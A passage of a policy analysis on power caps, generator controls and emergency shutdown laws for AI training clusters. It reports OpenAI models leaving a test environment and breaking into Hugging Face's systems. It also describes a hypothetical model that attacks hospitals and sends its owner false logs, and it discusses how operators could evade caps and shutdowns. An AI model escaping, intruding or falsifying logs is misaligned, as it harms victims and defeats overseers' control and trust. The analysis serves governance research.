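| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.1 MW | 0.6 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 11 MW | 6 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 111 MW | 63 MW |

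A power cap could plausibly help enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, since few ordinary buildings use 60 MW. It would work poorly for stricter limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². At 3.5 picojoules per FLOP, a run of 10²² FLOP uses 9.7 MWh, a little less than an average American home uses in a year.

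A power cap also limits the rate of training, while these limits apply to the total training for one model. Under the same cap, an operator could do three times as much training in three years as in one. Few developers would want to wait that long, because better chips and algorithms would make the run outdated before it finished.

### Why the cap would have to fall

A fixed cap on power allows more training each time the operator installs more efficient chips. Computing per megawatt rose by a factor of 1.7 between the first Colossus in September 2024 and Colossus 2 in June 2026. Two sites are weak evidence of a trend, but if that pace continued, computing per megawatt would double about every 27 months. A 100 MW cap would then allow twice as much training after 27 months and four times as much after 54. To keep the amount constant, the authority would have to lower the cap to 50 MW and then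 to 25 MW.

The authority would need a recent figure for the energy each site uses per FLOP, which depends on the type of chip, the number format and the utilisation. It would also need the legal power to lower the limit for an existing site. An operator that had paid for a 100 MW plant would probably demand compensation or a long transition.

If the authority set one power cap for every site, it would have to base the cap on the best chips available, and sites with older chips could do much less computing. If it set a separate cap for each site, it would need to know which chips were there. But with a reliable list of those chips, it could limit the chips themselves, which is a more direct way to limit training. The power cap would then mainly be a check on whether the list was complete.

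Another advantage of networking limits over a power cap is that they would mostly spare inference. Under a power cap, the operator chooses which work to give up and may well choose inference. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes limiting how fast AI chips can exchange data, or how many can communicate during one run, but predicts only modest near-term benefits. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links can carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training.

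### Electricity, generators and chips as points of control

Chips became the usual target for AI governance because of four properties. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes computing power as detectable, excludable and quantifiable, with a supply chain dominated by a few companies. The table shows how far electricity and the machines that generate it share these properties.

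| Property | Electricity | Gas turbines and engines | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Large loads are, but their purpose is not | Yes, since they stand outdoors | At the factory, but not from outside a data centre |
| Excludable | A utility can refuse a customer, who can then generate power on site | Sellers can refuse a buyer, who can turn to used units or other technologies | Governments can restrict exports, though some chips are smuggled |
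| Quantifiable | Exactly in megawatt-hours, roughly in FLOP | In megawatts, including spares | By number and peak rate |
| Few suppliers | No | Few for the largest turbines, many for smaller machines | One company makes about 90% of the most advanced |

Electricity is most useful for detecting large AI clusters, although a large load could also come from other computing. Ansari notes that climate simulation and financial modelling, for example, cannot be told apart from AI training by power readings alone. Electricity is least useful for excluding operators, because they can generate it themselves from gas, diesel, falling water or sunlight, and no government can prevent another country from doing the same.

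Generators are more like chips, because a company has to buy them from someone. The moratorium bill would block exports of "computing infrastructure hardware" for AI use in countries without comparable safeguards, but its list of that hardware consists of chips and products that contain them, such as computers, networking equipment and data storage. The bill has no rule for turbines, and the other proposals above do not cover generators either.

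During the existing turbine shortage, developers who faced long waits turned to piston engines, fuel cells and rebuilt aircraft engines. They would probably do the same if turbines were restricted, so an authority would have to restrict nearly every kind of generator, including many that hospitals and factories use. Even a restriction on gas turbines alone would mostly affect other buyers, since data centres accounted for only 21% of US orders in 2025. A rule based on the buyer's purpose would spare those other buyers, but a buyer could state a false purpose or resell the turbine.

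Restrictions on new equipment also don't affect equipment already installed. A gas turbine can run for decades, so an operator could keep using one through several generations of chips. A ban on chip sales takes effect sooner, because an operator has to replace its chips to keep up with competitors. Ansari warns that the concentration of chip manufacturing is declining, so this advantage may not last.

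There is still an argument for using electricity as well as chips. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people can smuggle or stockpile chips but cannot easily move a site of several hundred megawatts. It argues that controls on energy and on chips may fail for different reasons, so each can cover some of the other's gaps. For example, a hundred thousand smuggled H100s would still need about 140 MW. This is a better argument for using power use to find such a cluster than for rationing turbines.

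### Proposals for an emergency shutdown

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the leading US proposal for stopping a dangerous AI system, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to "stop inference", "terminate user access" and "shut down" their systems. After a serious incident, the homeland security secretary could order a company to use these powers. The bill does not mention electricity. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its experimental models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

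The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would have no direct access to a company's servers and no switch of its own. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the model's weights (its parameters).

The bill probably would not cover an order to stop a frontier training run. It applies to an AI system only if developing it used more than $100 million worth of computing, the company offers it to outsiders, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The example run would meet the first condition, since it would take about 70 million H100-hours and cost $140 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. But a model that is still in training has no customers, so it would probably not meet the other two.

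The maximum fine for disobeying an emergency order is $20 million a day. At the rate in Microsoft's contract with Nebius, a site with about 630 MW of GPU capacity brings in that much. The owner of a larger site could therefore earn more by disobeying than it paid in fines, until a court stepped in.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours limited regulation, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He also expects companies to do only what the law requires and stop competing on safety. His doubt about speed would apply at least as strongly to cutting power, which involves more organisations than an order to one company.

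Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, examined the electrical option directly. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They rank six possible responses, from the most precise to the least:

1. Detecting and monitoring the system's behaviour
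2. Voluntarily disconnecting it from the network or revoking its credentials
3. Having the developer shut down the model
4. Having the data centre's operator shut down the facility
5. Forcing network companies to disconnect it
6. Cutting its grid supply

Disconnecting a cluster from the grid comes last because it is the most costly and least precise option. Colgan and colleagues call it "at best a weak backstop", partly because backup power kept data centres running when they lost grid connection in two recent events. They consider a court order the realistic route if a company refuses to act. They diagnose the problem but do not propose a new authority to disconnect clusters.

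That research covered systems in use, which need much less computing than training and can run at many more sites. A frontier training run is easier to locate, which reduces one of the main obstacles the research identified, but the legal and electrical obstacles remain.

The clearest published description of a complete power cut is in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which lists "Unplug the data center from its primary and backup power supply" among ways to prove that no large training run is under way. A cooperative operator that had agreed to a pause could do this to convince a verifier. Texas already requires equipment for disconnecting large customers, but the utility may use it only in an electricity shortage.

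### Who can physically stop a cluster

An authority that did get the legal power to disconnect a cluster would still have to find the people who control the supply.

| Supply | Who can stop it | What may keep the chips running |
|---|---|---|
| Grid without backup, as for the GPUs at Fairwater Atlanta | Utility or operator | Nothing on site |
| Grid with diesel backup | Utility for the grid, operator for the generators | One or two days of fuel, longer with deliveries or a reduced load |
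| Off-grid gas plant | Plant's owner, often the operator, or the gas supplier | Stored fuel or a second pipeline |
| Direct line from a dam | Dam's owner or the operator | Backup generation or a grid connection |
| Grid and on-site gas, as at Colossus 2 | TVA for the grid, SpaceX or its gas supplier for the turbines | Whichever source remains, plus batteries |

A utility can cut a cluster's grid power by opening a switch outside the site, without the operator's consent. It can't do this when the power comes from an on-site gas plant. If the operator owns the plant, its own staff control the generators, and the nearest outsider with any control is the company that delivers the gas. Some operators instead buy power from a separate company that owns the generators, and an authority could also order that company to stop supplying it.

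Closing a gas pipeline cuts a site's power more slowly and less precisely than opening an electrical switch. The same pipeline may supply homes or other power plants, and the site may have stored liquefied gas or engines that can burn a second fuel. If the site has its own branch line, the gas company can close the valve on that line without affecting anyone else.

A hydroelectric dam needs no fuel, so a cluster whose operator owned the dam and had no grid connection could keep running without deliveries from any outside company. The government could withdraw the dam's licence, but someone would still have to go to the site and disconnect the power. Most dams that supply data centres today have separate owners, who could disconnect the line and sell the power elsewhere.

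Dedicated generation also removes the main reason for treating a power cut as a separate safeguard. In the ranking by Colgan and colleagues, an authority turns to the grid when the developer or the operator is unwilling or unable to act, or when the AI system has compromised their controls. At an off-grid site, the same operator runs the computers and the power plant, so whatever keeps it from shutting down the computers may also keep it from cutting their power.

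An agreement could restore the option of an outside switch by requiring one between the chips and all their power sources, including the batteries. The verifier's staff could guard it. The switch would go in the same place as a meter that has to cover backup power. As with the meter, a single switch could not cover every source at sites with batteries inside the racks.

### What a stop achieves

Cutting the power stops the computation but leaves the model intact. The operator usually loses only a few minutes' work and can resume from the last checkpoint when the power returns.

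A training run that loses power can also resume at another site from a saved checkpoint. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 14 terabytes, which a link of 100 gigabits per second can copy in about 19 minutes. If the other site already has a copy, no transfer is needed. The main constraint is finding a second cluster with free chips.

Suppose an authority stops the example run after 60 of its 100 days. If the operator has a quarter as many of the same chips elsewhere, the remaining 40 days of work will take 160 days, and the run will finish about four months late. If the operator has an equally large cluster available, the delay may be less than a day. If it has no other chips, the delay will last as long as the power is off. To stop the run for good, an authority would therefore have to secure the stored copies or prevent the operator from using other clusters.

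A mistaken shutdown also does less harm because the model survives it. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares cutting power to a prison sentence that a court can fully reverse, because people can turn the machine back on. The comparison holds only while people control the power supply, and it ignores lost revenue. At the Nebius rate, a wrongful one-week shutdown of a gigawatt of GPU capacity would cost about $220 million.

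### Training across several sites

A developer could evade a site cap by dividing a training run among several sites, but the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data. The updates for a model with a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes in 16-bit numbers. Two sites that exchanged them in every one-second iteration would need to send 16 terabits per second in each direction. If each site instead trained its own copy of the model and exchanged updates every 100 iterations, the average would fall to 160 gigabits per second. The copies would drift apart between exchanges, which can make the training less effective.

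Large companies are already building for training across multiple sites. When Microsoft described its Atlanta site in November 2025, it said that large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space of a single facility, and that it had built a dedicated optical network to connect its Fairwater sites. This is good evidence of demand for training across sites, but the description doesn't establish how much efficiency such a run loses. Anthropic has also forecast that a future frontier run will need 5 GW, which is more than any single site has in Epoch AI's projections.

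Developers may be able to spread a run more widely than they do now. Scher and Thiergart expect that without restrictions, developers would use a few large data centres because it is efficient, but that someone evading an agreement would accept the lower efficiency of many small ones. They suggest that sites with as few as 5,000 chips each could collectively carry out a large run, so they favour tracking chips over searching for data centres.

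A limit on a country's total power is harder to evade by splitting a run across sites, because it covers every site. Under a 100 MW per-site cap, a 5 GW run would need 50 sites at the limit, all large enough for satellites to detect reliably. The smaller example run uses 41 MW, so it would fit under the cap without being split.

An emergency stop is also harder when training is spread across sites. If the sites exchange updates in every iteration, stopping one halts the whole job until the operator reorganises it. If each site trains its own copy of the model for long periods, the others can carry on. An authority would then have to stop all the sites at about the same time, and they may be under several governments. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) makes a similar point about finished AI systems, which run on many computers and have "no single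 plug to pull".

### Relocation abroad

Strict limits in one country could push training to another. Senator John Fetterman opposed the US moratorium for this reason, agreeing with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that it would amount to waving a "surrender flag" to China. A company could also rent a foreign cluster and copy its model there in minutes.

Advocates of limits can reply that a new gigawatt site takes years to build, so a company cannot move much of its computing at once. The relocation objection remains strong against a limit that only one country adopts, but is weakest against a joint limit for the United States and China, which have most of the largest clusters. The moratorium bill tries to prevent relocation by blocking exports of computing hardware to countries without similar laws, which again depends on controlling chips. Blocking exports would not stop a country that makes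 its own chips, as China does.

### Harm to other users

A data centre that houses an AI cluster may also run systems for hospitals, banks and public services. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, opposed the moratorium by arguing that data centres support telehealth, air travel and financial transactions. The moratorium bill would leave existing services running, so this argument applies more directly to cutting a site's power.

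Scher and Thiergart would reduce the harm by keeping AI chips and other computers in separate facilities. If they share a building, the operator could unplug only the AI servers, and inspectors or cameras could confirm that it had done so. The Kill Switch Act would have officials consider gradual measures first, such as reducing a system's computing or moving its users to an earlier version. These measures are more precise than a power cut, but they rely on the operator's cooperation or on inspectors inside the building.

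Disconnecting a very large site could also disturb the grid, as the sudden loss of data-centre load in Northern Virginia did in July 2026. A utility would therefore want to reduce a gigawatt site's supply in stages, with the grid operator's help. This would take minutes longer than opening one switch, but the delay would matter little for a training run that lasts months.

### Power and danger

Megawatts are a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A cap on power would treat a cluster used to design medicines the same as one used to train a model for cyberattacks. It would also miss dangerous systems that need little power. In the main example in Colgan and colleagues' paper, a mid-sized company adapts an existing model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented computers, so a limit on large training sites would not affect it. The system breaks into a few hundred organisations,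 including hospitals, and sends its owner false logs.

The July incident at OpenAI also happened during testing rather than training. A cap on training power would have prevented it only by delaying the models involved, and could not have stopped them once they were trained.

Supporters of limits can answer that the most capable new models still tend to come from the largest training runs. Slowing those runs would delay capabilities that nobody has yet and give governments and researchers more time to prepare. This is a reasonable case for limiting total capacity, where a rough measure may be good enough, but a much weaker case for using a site's megawatts to decide which model is too dangerous to train, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given capability. If regulators lowered a power cap as chips became more efficient, the number of FLOP available would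 stay constant, but developers could still use them to train increasingly capable models.
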